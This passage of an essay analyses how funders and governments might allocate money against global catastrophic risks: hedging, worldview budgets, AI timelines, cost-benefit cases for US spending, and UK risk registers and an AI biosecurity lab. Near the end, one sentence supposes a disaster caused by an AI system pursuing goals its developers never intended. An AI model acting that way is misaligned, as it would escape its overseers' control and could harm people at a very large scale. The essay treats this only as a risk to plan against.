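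The argument is weakest where it extends results from small groups to governments. Laboratory volunteers share a goal and have little to lose, while ministers and rival states often want different things and have reasons to hide what they know. Better discussion may not settle disputes about distant risks either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, four months of debate hardly changed how much experts and superforecasters disagreed. Better decision-making may also help a group build a dangerous technology faster.

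These doubts are a reason to start with groups whose job is to reduce risk and whose judgements someone can check. A health agency could ask its advisers for independent forecasts before they meet, record their revised forecasts afterwards, and compare both sets with what happens. This would cost little, and the agency would know within a few disease seasons whether its meetings made the forecasts better or worse.

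## Concentrating or hedging when the future is uncertain

A funder who wants the highest expected value should put her money into the best option until its returns fall to the level of the next best. Many funders hedge instead, spreading their effort so that the result is acceptable under several views of the world. Hedging achieves less by their own best estimate, so they need a reason to do it.

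### Reasons that remain when returns do not diminish

Diminishing returns are the most familiar reason to split a budget. But even if the last dollar spent on each option achieved as much as the first, a funder might still want to split her money because she doubts her model, because people disagree about values, or because she wants to keep her options open.

Doubt about the model is easy to justify. In 2023, researchers at Rethink Priorities modelled 12 hypothetical projects and judged three implausibly effective. Those three would reduce existential risk by 55 to 567 basis points per billion dollars, and the other nine by no more than about 7. Sempere's ambitious threshold of $4.2 million per basis point equals about 240 basis points per billion dollars, well within the implausible range.

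But uncertainty alone is a weaker reason to spread money than it seems. Suppose project A has a 60 per cent chance of removing 10 basis points of extinction risk and project B has a 50 per cent chance of doing the same. Putting everything into A removes 6 basis points on average, with a 40 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money equally removes 5.5 on average and, if the projects succeed or fail independently, lowers the chance of achieving nothing to 20 per cent. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival should still choose A, because a 60 per cent chance of removing 10 basis points improves the odds of survival as much as removing 6 for certain, which is more than the 5.5 expected from the split.

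Doubt can also change which option is best. Suppose a typical project removes 2 basis points, and a funder estimates that a speculative project would remove 10 and a well-studied one 6. Because the evidence for the speculative project is thin, she might move its estimate three quarters of the way back towards 2, and the other estimate only a quarter of the way. The estimates would then be 4 and 5, and she should put the whole budget into the well-studied project.

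Uncertainty is a good reason to split funding between fields when the funder can learn something and act on it. Suppose she has $100 million to spend this year and another $100 million next year. Spending $100 million on field A removes 6 basis points of risk. Spending the same amount on field B has a 25 per cent chance of removing 16 basis points and a 75 per cent chance of removing only 2, for an average of 5.5. If nobody funds B this year, its specialists will leave and nobody will find out which figure is right. Any grant of $10 million or more keeps them in the field and reveals the right figure.

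| This year's budget | Removed this year | Expected next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 6.00 | 6.00 | 12.00 |
| 10% to B | 5.95 | 8.50 | 14.45 |
| 50% to B | 5.75 | 8.50 | 14.25 |

A small grant to the apparently worse field raises the expected total by a fifth. A large grant raises it slightly less, because money beyond the first $10 million provides no further information. Open Philanthropy similarly justified working in several fields at once by saying that its staff would already have experience elsewhere if its best guess changed.

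### Broad and targeted attempts to shape the future

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later made grants at Open Philanthropy, compared broad and targeted attempts to improve the distant future in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The main issue is again how much to trust a model of the future. Broad attempts rely on benefits that spread in unforeseeable ways, as when better schooling for talented children leads to discoveries decades later. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth.

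Broad work in this sense goes well beyond systemic preparedness, because it includes economic growth, science and better political judgement. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* distinguishes the number of paths by which a project could help from the number of steps along each path, two features that people often confuse. Promoting peace could reduce existential risk by many paths, each with many steps. A food reserve also helps in several disasters, but getting the stored food to people takes only a few steps in each, so it depends much less on unforeseeable effects than promoting peace does.

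The usual argument for broad work comes from history. Beckstead imagined someone in 1500 who read about telephones in a novel and wanted to help future people communicate well over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would have been useless, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its opponents might have helped. The writer Gwern Branwen made the same point about existential risk. A person in England in 1500 who wanted to prevent the end of the world might have spent a lifetime studying the Devil, and would have done more good by contributing to economic growth or science.

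Ord replies that these comparisons are misleading, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about 1950. We can study nuclear weapons in a way that someone in 1500 could not. He adds that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. If returns were logarithmic, the next dollar would achieve as much in broad work only if broad work were tens of thousands of times as important or tractable. However, much of that broad spending has other purposes, so some kinds of broad work may be far more neglected than broad work as a whole.

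In 2013 Beckstead thought nobody knew which approach was better. One of his rough calculations shows why. He supposed a 1 per cent chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next century, a 1 per cent chance that it would become a major nuclear war, and a 1 per cent chance that such a war would cause extinction. If faster progress took humanity through this period in 99 years instead of 100, the risk of war might fall by a hundredth:

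1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 100 million

He put humanity's expected future at 10 billion years or more, so this tiny reduction would be worth about 100 years of civilisation. But he accepted that someone else might calculate that faster progress would shorten that expected future by 100 years. The indirect effects of ordinary work could be large, and nobody could say whether they were good or bad.

By 2017 Beckstead had moved towards targeted work. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (Wiblin, 2017), he said he had once suspected that better-informed people had an unstated argument against worrying about AI, but after years of debate he had largely not heard one. He also thought broad work was less neglected, since every company that wants to succeed is in effect working for economic growth.

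In the same interview, he said that people should favour broad work if they think it impossible to plan more than five or ten years ahead for technologies that don't yet exist, and targeted work if they think people can anticipate at least some dangers and prepare for them effectively. A funder can apply this test to each risk separately, choosing targeted work on asteroids, whose paths astronomers can calculate, and broader capacities against threats that nobody has yet described.

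Broad work can also do harm, because growth and better tools help people who create dangers as well as people who reduce them. When Wiblin raised this objection, Beckstead replied that growing societies tend to be more peaceful. He also distinguished risks that add up each year humanity spends in a certain state, such as having large nuclear arsenals, from risks it must face once on reaching a new stage, such as advanced AI. Faster progress shortens exposure to the first kind but leaves less time to prepare for the second. The superforecasters put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at about 0.05 per cent a year, so if faster growth ended that danger five years sooner, it would avoid about 0.25 percentage points of risk. A larger rise in the chance of an AI catastrophe would outweigh that benefit.

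### Separate budgets for separate views

Some disagreements are about values, or about what counts as good evidence, and more research may never settle them. Around the end of 2017, Open Philanthropy planned to handle such disagreements through "worldview diversification", giving separate budgets to different sets of moral and empirical beliefs. One budget would aim to improve the long-term future, while others would help people or animals within a few decades. Each would have its own standard for a good grant. Open Philanthropy expected to put at least half of its money into the long-term budget and about 10 per cent into charity with a simple, well-supported case for helping people in need.

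An invented example shows what separate budgets can achieve. A funder has $100 million and is unsure between two moral views. One counts only lives saved among people alive today. The other also counts future generations and so gives most weight to preventing extinction. Her credence (degree of belief) is 60 per cent in the present-day view and 40 per cent in the long-term view. A targeted portfolio would reduce extinction risk by 10 basis points and save 8 million lives in expectation. A general preparedness portfolio would reduce extinction risk by 2 basis points but save 24 million lives, mostly in disasters that humanity would survive anyway. General preparedness therefore ranks first on the present-day view and second on the long-term view.

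To maximise the average, she weights each view's result by her credence in that view. This requires a common unit, and the answer depends on which one she chooses. With 8 billion people alive, a basis point is worth 800,000 lives on the present-day view. Suppose it is worth 1 billion on the long-term view, because so many people might live later. She can hold the value of a life fixed across the two views and average in lives, or hold the value of a basis point fixed and average in basis points. The table assumes that returns do not diminish. Its last column is a compromise, perhaps a set of pandemic defences, that is not the best option on either view.

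| | All targeted | All general | Split by credence | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day view: lives saved | 8 million | 24 million | 17.6 million | 20 million |
| Long-term view: basis points removed | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Average, fixing the value of a life | 4.0 billion lives | 0.8 billion | 2.1 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Average, fixing the value of a basis point | 10 points | 18.8 | 15.3 | 18.2 |

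If she fixes the value of a life, the targeted portfolio wins easily, even with only 1 per cent credence in the long-term view, but if she fixes the value of a basis point, general preparedness wins. Her forecasts and credences are the same in both calculations, and neither unit is obviously the right one. Open Philanthropy found the same problem when it compared people with chickens. Fixing the value of a human life favoured spending on chickens, while fixing the value of a chicken's life favoured spending on people.

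Splitting by credence gives $60 million to general preparedness and $40 million to targeted work. This avoids having to choose a unit, and by either view's standard the split achieves at least half of what the whole budget could. But the compromise is better than the split on both views, and a manager who looked only for the best project by her own standard would never choose the compromise. Separate budgets therefore work best if their managers can make joint grants and trade.

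Open Philanthropy thought a simple equal split was crude and wanted to allow such trades. It also wanted to give a view more money when an unusually good opportunity arose under that view. This is sensible, but it gives the people who set the budgets a lot of discretion, so two of them could agree on every credence and still divide the money differently.

### Rethink Priorities and attitudes to risk

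Rethink Priorities made such judgements explicit in its Cross-Cause Fund, launched in 2026, which divides donations among charitable funds for global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does in each fund and how quickly that falls as the fund receives more money. They make these estimates for six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years ahead, and for eight attitudes to risk. They then score the funds under 14 worldviews and use their credence in each worldview to recommend a split, assuming a total budget of $200 million. The model treats diminishing returns and disagreement about values separately, so a user can see how much each contributes to the result.

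A worldview's score for a fund is the fund's impact in each period multiplied by the weight that the worldview gives that period. In reply to a reader, Rethink Priorities confirmed that any meaningful weight on the years beyond 500 gives work on catastrophic risk a very large score. Those years don't decide the whole allocation because some of the 14 worldviews give them no weight. The result therefore depends heavily on how much credence the researchers give to those worldviews.

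A funder who maximizes expected value and faces constant returns needs only a best guess to put everything into one cause, just as someone can take the road more likely to be right without being sure of it. Rethink Priorities' claim that doing so requires extremely high confidence in one's moral and empirical judgements is therefore too strong. The claim is more convincing for funders who accept one of the other reasons to hedge, or who are averse to risk.

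Different kinds of risk aversion can favour different work. A funder who especially wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world has an extra reason to reduce the chance of extinction. One who wants to be confident that her own money made a difference has reason to prefer dependable projects, such as a food reserve that also helps in ordinary disasters. One who gives extra weight to harm will avoid projects that might backfire.

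The risk of backfiring can matter a good deal. One of the hypothetical projects from 2023 had a 20 per cent chance of affecting existential risk at all, and a 55 per cent chance that any effect would be good. It would therefore help in 11 per cent of cases, do harm in 9 per cent and achieve nothing in the rest. Suppose it removes 10 basis points when it helps and adds 5 when it does harm:

(11% × 10) − (9% × 5) = 0.65 basis points removed on average

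If the funder gives harm double weight, the result falls to 0.2. If she gives it triple weight, the result falls to −0.25 and she should reject the project. This objection is strongest for speculative work that could speed up a dangerous technology, and it hardly applies to storing grain.

### How soon transformative AI might arrive

In 2017 Beckstead thought very powerful AI would probably take more than a couple of decades to arrive, but that it was important to prepare for it arriving sooner. Coefficient Giving now says that many experts expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, possibly within the next few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work is still uncertain but has also moved towards earlier dates, citing rapid progress in capabilities, AI systems that write software, the revenue of AI companies and personal daily use of AI. These are good reasons to plan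 for an early arrival, but none of them shows that it will happen. The large change in informed expectations over nine years is also a reason not to rely on one date.

The arrival date of transformative AI matters because some projects take much longer than others to produce a benefit. Suppose AI will arrive either within five years or more than ten years from now, and two projects cost the same. The first, a technical safeguard, would be ready in a year and would remove 2 basis points of risk if AI arrives early, but would be obsolete if AI arrives late. The second, a new regulatory institution, would take ten years to build and would remove 5 basis points if AI arrives late.

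| Chance that AI arrives early | Safeguard: expected points removed | Institution: expected points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The safeguard is better only if the chance of an early arrival is above about 71 per cent. A funder could think an early arrival more likely than not and still do better to fund the institution, because the institution would achieve more when it helped than the safeguard would. But if AI arrives late, other people will have years to build such an institution, so her contribution might only get it built sooner. If AI arrives early, nobody will have a second chance to fund the safeguard. Allowing for this difference would lower the 71 per cent threshold.

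In general, a short horizon favours grants to existing teams, tests of current AI systems, and emergency plans that officials could use next year, while a long one favours training researchers, building institutions and replacing infrastructure.

The horizon also affects work on other risks. In the survey version of the resilient-foods model, the research stays useful for 20 years. If AI transformed the world after four years and either solved the problem of nuclear war or made it irrelevant, the research would provide only a fifth of the benefit. On the superforecasters' estimates, its cost would rise from $140 million to $700 million per basis point, close to the $820 million for AI safety. Anyone who expects transformative AI soon should discount slow, durable preparations in this way.

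Coefficient Giving has responded by hedging. In 2025 Claire Zabel launched a team at Coefficient to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and spread their work across different possible arrival dates. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

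A separate team is sensible because the best plan for the next three years may look poor to people planning for twenty. It leaves open how much money each horizon should get, and faster approval leaves less time to spot weaknesses in a plan. Coefficient also thinks money today is worth more than money in two years, because hiring and planning take time. This argument is convincing for new organisations under either forecast, since an institute that opens sooner is useful whether AI arrives early or late.

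### Whether controlling AI should come first

A funder who expects AI to progress quickly must still decide what to prepare for. Much AI safety research is about alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In 2025 Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued that preparing for rapid progress involves much more than alignment.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* gives the example of rules for using outer space. A country or company with a temporary lead in technology might claim resources across the solar system first. It could gain up to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and so dominate everyone else permanently without fighting a war. AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted would not prevent this, and might make it easier.

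MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that humanity could avoid catastrophe and still achieve far less than it might have. He presents work on this problem as a complement to preventing extinction and AI takeover.

Even if losing control of AI would make all other preparation worthless, the risk of losing control reduces the expected value of that preparation only in proportion to its probability. In a simple model, the value of the future is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the share of its potential that humanity then achieves. With a 90 per cent chance of keeping control and a 40 per cent share, the value is 36 per cent. Raising the chance of control by one percentage point adds 0.4 points of value, while raising the share by one point adds 0.9. The risk of losing control therefore reduces the value of the other work by only a tenth. If the chance of keeping control were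 10 per cent, with the same share, the reduction would be nine tenths, and raising the chance of control by one point would add four times as much value as raising the share by one point.

The reply is therefore strong for people who think loss of control is likely, and weak for those who accept an estimate close to Ord's 10 per cent. The model does not show which of the two is easier to improve, and nobody has good evidence about that.

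A better argument for dealing with control first is that other problems might be able to wait for AI's help. Beckstead expected that very powerful AI, if society succeeded in developing it, would solve many of the other risks. The argument works for problems that can wait, but it fails if one company or state could claim most of the available resources before anyone else had agreed on rules. A funder who puts most of her AI money into control could therefore reasonably spend some of the rest on decisions that would be hard to reverse.

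### A fixed minimum share for general preparedness

A funder who worries that general preparedness will always rank below AI work in her calculations could reserve a fixed minimum share of her budget for it, say 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy planned something similar for simple charity, making up the difference if its other rules gave such charity less than about 10 per cent.

With constant returns, reserving a minimum share of 10 per cent for one kind of work can't lose more than 10 per cent of what the whole budget would have achieved, unless the reserved work does harm. The loss is usually smaller. In the earlier comparison of equally priced projects, the AI safety project removed 0.200 percentage points of risk on Ord's estimates and the broad measure removed 0.131. Moving a tenth of the money from the AI safety project to the broad measure would lower the total risk reduction by about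 3.5 per cent, or by about 8.5 per cent if the broad measure did nothing about AI.

Whether this is worth paying depends on what the funder gets for it. One good reason to pay is that a team or facility would close without steady support and would be hard to rebuild. Another is that the money would test whether the work succeeds, as in field B. She may also have reason to pay if she gives real credence to a view on which recoverable disasters matter, or if nearly all her other grants rely on the same forecast about AI.

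These reasons also indicate how large the minimum should be. Often it should be a fixed sum rather than a percentage of the budget. If $10 million a year would keep a food-supply team together and pay for a realistic exercise, the funder needs to reserve $10 million whether her budget is $100 million or $1 billion. Ten per cent of the larger budget would be ten times what the team and the exercise need. A percentage makes more sense when she sets the minimum because she gives some credence to another view, since a share of every dollar she adds should then be spent according to that view.

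Without such a reason, a minimum share may only reflect the habit of spreading money evenly that Elga and colleagues found in their experiments. The funder can test for this habit by changing the labels. If she would reserve 10 per cent for "general preparedness" but 30 per cent once someone had listed food, power and communications separately, her budget depends on how the options are listed. She should also ask whether she would keep the minimum if a government took over the same work, or if two years of exercises showed that the plans failed. It helps to write down in advance what she expects the money to achieve and what result would lead her to stop.

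## What governments should fund

A foundation could keep a food-supply team together for $10 million a year, but only a government has the money and legal powers to feed a whole country after its harvest fails. Yet governments spend little on guarding against the worst disasters. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and that much of this would do little against the most extreme biological threats.

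### Why governments underinvest

Economists would call protection from a global catastrophe a public good. One country can enjoy it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can exclude a country that refuses to pay. Suppose the United States paid for a programme that saved 5 million lives in expectation, spread evenly over the world's population. Only about 4 per cent of the people saved would be American, so a government that counted only its own citizens would ignore nearly all of the benefit. Other beneficiaries are not born yet, so they cannot vote or pay taxes.

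Elections make the problem worse. If the programme lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over ten years, the chance that it prevents one during a given four-year term is about 1 in 2,500. Even if it did prevent one, voters would see only that nothing had happened. Voters can see disaster relief, so politicians who want credit have more reason to fund relief than preparation. Shulman and Thornley add that few people know much about these risks, so calls to reduce them win little public support.

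People may be more receptive than that suggests. In a recent survey in New Zealand, a majority supported government planning and strategy for catastrophic threats such as nuclear conflict, engineered pandemics and AI. The researchers still consider the country underprepared, for example in its energy security and in the industrial supplies its farms need. But supporting planning in a survey costs people nothing, so the result does not show that they would vote for higher taxes to pay for it.

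Only governments can ratify a ban on nuclear tests, take their missiles off high alert, or empower international inspectors to investigate a suspected bioweapons programme. Many of these measures are cheap. Ord recommends a budget of $80 million a year for the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The usual obstacle is getting rival states to agree, and experts also disagree about how much some of the nuclear measures would help.

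### The cost-benefit argument

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if it cares only about Americans. They use the same cost-benefit analysis that US agencies use to assess road safety and pollution rules.

The method starts with the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.8 million in its main estimate, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

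Shulman and Thornley estimate the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. (The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament used a much lower threshold, a tenth of humanity.) They combine Ord's estimates for AI (10 per cent) and engineered pandemics (3 per cent) with his 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war, and get a risk of 17 per cent a century, or about 1.85 per cent a decade. An average American would then have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

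Their proposed programme would cost about $320 billion over the same ten years.

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | $176.4 billion |
| A network to detect new pathogens in wastewater and waterways | $122.4 billion |
| The Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing nuclear risk | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |

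To be cautious, they assume a cost of $400 billion and suppose that the programme lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by only 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, a catastrophe that kills 5 billion would kill at least five Americans in nine, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points:

0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

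The benefits arrive later than the costs, so the calculation discounts them. Shulman and Thornley use the highest standard rate, 7 per cent a year, and treat all the benefits as arriving at the end of the decade:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme's benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. An estimated 80 per cent of the years of life saved, worth $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost even without counting future generations.

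The margin is smaller with another common method, which values years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per healthy year, the benefit is about $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the full programme would fail the cost-benefit test, although Shulman and Thornley believe many parts of it would still pass.

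The calculation also shows why countries need to share the cost. A country of 5 million people that valued lives at the same rate would gain less than $10 billion from the programme, so it could not justify paying for it alone. On these cautious assumptions, even the United States could not justify spending $1 trillion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but a group of countries could.

### If the risk is ten times smaller

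The 0.1-point cut is the weakest number in the argument. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that match the best evidence about ours, and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to picture, but the number is still their judgement. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

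The table shows the ratio of benefits to costs for several possible cuts. The cautious column uses a value of $7 million per life and a 7 per cent discount rate, and the standard column uses $11.8 million and 3 per cent.

| Cut in the risk over ten years | Cautious | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.1 | 20 |
| 0.1 points | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 0.05 points | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 points | 0.16 | 0.4 |

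The programme fails by a wide margin in both columns if the cut is a tenth of the 0.1 points they assume. If the cut is a tenth of their best estimate, whether the programme passes depends on how the government values lives and discounts the future.

A cut of 0.1 percentage points is quite possible. On Ord's figures, that is about a twentieth of the total risk of 1.85 per cent a decade. If the total were a tenth as large, 0.185 per cent, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the same cut. The superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 9 per cent and of extinction at 1 per cent, or roughly 1.2 and 0.13 per cent a decade. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion falls between the tournament's definitions of the two, so their forecasts imply a risk between those figures, and 0.185 per cent is near the bottom of that range.

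A government that accepts the lower figures should still consider funding parts of the programme, because their costs differ widely. The AI and nuclear work costs at most $20 billion and, on the cautious assumptions, pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.003 points. Even if the risks from AI and nuclear war were a tenth of Ord's estimates, this would mean removing only about 2 per cent of them. Nobody can show that $20 billion would achieve this, but it is a much easier target than removing half of the total risk.

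The other $300 billion goes to pandemics, and there is a separate argument for spending it. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such pandemics happen about once a century, the chance of one is 1 per cent a year, and cutting that by a fifth is worth:

0.2% × $16 trillion = $32 billion a year

This is slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost each year, about $30 billion, and it doesn't rely on any forecast of unprecedented events. But if the measures cut the risk by a tenth instead of a fifth, ordinary pandemics alone would not justify them.

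The UK Government's forecast would strengthen the argument. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of a severe pandemic from an unknown pathogen at 5 to 25 per cent within five years, or about 1 to 6 per cent a year. If the annual risk is near the top of that range, a cut of 0.2 percentage points would remove less than a twentieth of it.

### A limited role for future generations

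People who agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse than a war with survivors may think this method misses what matters most. Shulman and Thornley reply that the argument from future generations implies policies too extreme for a democracy to adopt. If the loss of all future people outweighs almost everything else, a government should cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in the chance of extinction. It might, for example, build sealed underground colonies or pay researchers large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies. Voters would reject such a policy, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should respect that.

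They give concern for future generations a smaller role. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens are willing to pay for their moral commitments as well as for their own safety. American law has a precedent for this in the Department of Justice's assessment of rules on access for disabled people, which considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If each American would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for people alive now, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild.

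In one survey, 23 per cent of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they also asked people to imagine a much better future. These shifts suggest that many people have no settled view that a government could use to set a budget, though advocates could also take them as a sign that they can persuade the public.

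Shulman and Thornley also claim that policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy devoted to future generations. Their reasons are that the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test and that each measure leaves less risk for the next one to reduce. For example, if safer research halved a 1 per cent risk from engineered pathogens, a detection network that halved the remaining risk would remove only 0.25 percentage points.

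This argument is convincing for spending on a single risk but less so overall, because even Shulman and Thornley's best estimate of a 0.5-percentage-point cut would leave nearly three quarters of the 1.85 per cent risk in place. The two policies would be close only if the remaining risk were very hard to reduce at any price, and they do not estimate how hard it is.

### The United States

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) carried out the assessment at RAND, an American research organisation, and the Department of Homeland Security published it that autumn.

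The Act, as quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction, so a permanent collapse with survivors does not qualify. It covers such a collapse under global catastrophic risk, which includes anything that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. These definitions avoid some of the arguments about humanity's potential, and they let officials study a collapse without first deciding whether it would be permanent.

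RAND examined the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its main finding, according to a RAND newsletter archived by Political Emails, is that global catastrophic risk has risen in recent years and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The natural hazards of asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes are exceptions. This pattern supports spending extra money on risks that people create, though it doesn't show how much any programme would reduce them.

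In March 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, that told officials to move away from all-hazards planning, which builds capacities needed in any disaster. The order calls instead for a "risk-informed" approach, in which estimates of particular risks guide spending.

| Due | Product |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A National Resilience Strategy |
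| September 2025 | Reviews of policy on critical infrastructure and on keeping the government running in an emergency |
| November 2025 | A review of preparedness and response policy, and a National Risk Register that puts numbers on risks |
| March 2026 | Proposals to simplify how the federal government organises preparedness |

These are plans and recommendations, and the order itself provides no money. The clearest evidence of success would be the government changing what it buys because of the figures in a register.

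The order also calls for states, local governments and individuals to do more. *White House signs executive order examining state and local preparedness*, from the National Association of Counties, notes that the order itself does not transfer any duties or costs to them. Giving states more responsibility would make sense for wildfires and hurricanes, which they know well and whose damage they bear, but it would work badly for global catastrophes, because a state has even less reason than a nation to pay for protection that mostly helps people elsewhere. By the calculation above, a state of 10 million people would gain about $20 billion from Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme.

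### The United Kingdom

Britain combines the two approaches that the American order treats as alternatives. Its government keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks and publishes a public version, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026). The register lists 95 risks, including eight linked scenarios. Officials estimate how likely each one is within two to five years and how much damage a "reasonable worst-case scenario" would do. Defence Online (2026) reported that the edition published in July added seven risks, including cyberattacks and interference in elections and other democratic processes.

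The UK Government's Resilience Action Plan (2025) adds an all-hazards approach to departments' plans for each risk in the classified assessment, because nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold. Covid-19 is a strong argument for this approach. The government had based its worst-case pandemic on influenza, but the virus that caused the pandemic was a coronavirus.

The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) lists what the plan had produced after one year:

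- Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and a new pandemic strategy that drew on its first findings
- an internal assessment of 23 emergency response capabilities, with a team whose job was to challenge the results
- a trial of independent panels to examine the government's plans for crises that would affect the whole country

Much was still to come, including an energy resilience strategy, a public campaign on household preparation and the full report on Pegasus. The Cabinet Office's account is sometimes unclear about what is finished. In the foreword, the minister lists a transport strategy among the steps already taken, but according to a later page it is due to be published in 2026.

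This is a better record than a plan alone, since exercises and outside criticism can expose weaknesses. But the government has not published the assessment of the 23 capabilities, and outsiders can't tell from a list of completed documents whether any of those capabilities would cope with the worst cases.

### All-hazards or risk-informed?

The European Commission's Preparedness Union Strategy, also from March 2025, differed from US policy by adopting an all-hazards approach. It encouraged households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours, which would help after a storm but run out early in a month-long blackout. EU member states remain responsible for their own civil protection, so the strategy's results depend heavily on what they fund.

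Risk-informed planning is useful because it forces officials to justify why one risk gets more money than another, but it works poorly when the list of risks has gaps. The American order calls for a register of "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and the people who use it. That wording may not cover a disaster that is neither natural nor, in the usual sense, malign, such as one caused by an AI system pursuing goals its developers never intended.

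The British register has a different weakness. Its highest impact score is "catastrophic", which the loss of drinking water now receives, so human extinction could score no higher. Ord estimates a 10 per cent existential risk from AI over a century. If the risk is constant, that is about 0.5 per cent in five years, which falls in the second-lowest of the register's five likelihood bands. A water failure in a higher band would therefore rank above existential risk from AI, even though the possible harm is far smaller. The register also leaves out highly unlikely extremes by design.

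This is a sensible way to plan for emergencies that a country will probably face within five years. A government that also wants to reduce existential risk needs a second assessment with a longer horizon and an impact scale that extends beyond national disaster. RAND's study is closer to this because it has a 30-year horizon and a global scope.

### Britain's AI biosecurity laboratory

In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million (about $134 million) for an AI Biosecurity Lab, a good example of public money aimed at a specific risk. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab will at first work on detecting new biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. It will be an independent non-profit, free to hire specialists from industry and universities.

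The UK is putting £100 million into the AI biosecurity laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, but none of their share is cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*), so it would be misleading to say the laboratory has a budget of £300 million.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| British government | £100 million in funding |
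| OpenAI | £100 million in credits for computing and AI models, and access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration, and possibly access to its models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biological AI models and expertise |

Credits cannot pay a virologist's salary or equip a laboratory. Their value depends on how much the laboratory would otherwise have spent on the same services. If it would have spent £20 million, then £200 million in credits frees £20 million for other uses, and the remaining £180 million is worth only what the extra computing adds. The credits may also cost the companies much less to provide than the stated price. Access to the models could be worth more than the credits, since companies may withhold their most capable biological tools from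 ordinary customers.

Dependence on these companies is a smaller problem for the laboratory than for an organisation that tests their products. The laboratory's first job is to find and treat diseases, and it can do that well without criticising a supplier. If it later advises ministers on whether a new model makes bioweapons easier to build, its suppliers will have a direct interest in the answer.

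Stan reported that the government had not named a director, a site or a start date for the laboratory, or said how long its £100 million would last. If the money had to last five years, the laboratory would get £20 million a year, compared with the average of £1.4 billion a year that the government plans to spend on flood and coastal defences in England. Floods are far more frequent, so the gap does not prove that the laboratory gets too little.

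The laboratory was part of a package of about £600 million that the government presented as largely a defence against AI threats. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the laboratory and other work on pathogens receive £165 million, cyber defence £130 million, and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, £120 million. Most of the remaining £200 million or so supports British technology companies, AI research, regional projects and a chip design academy. These may be good investments, but few of them would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

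### What needs its own programme

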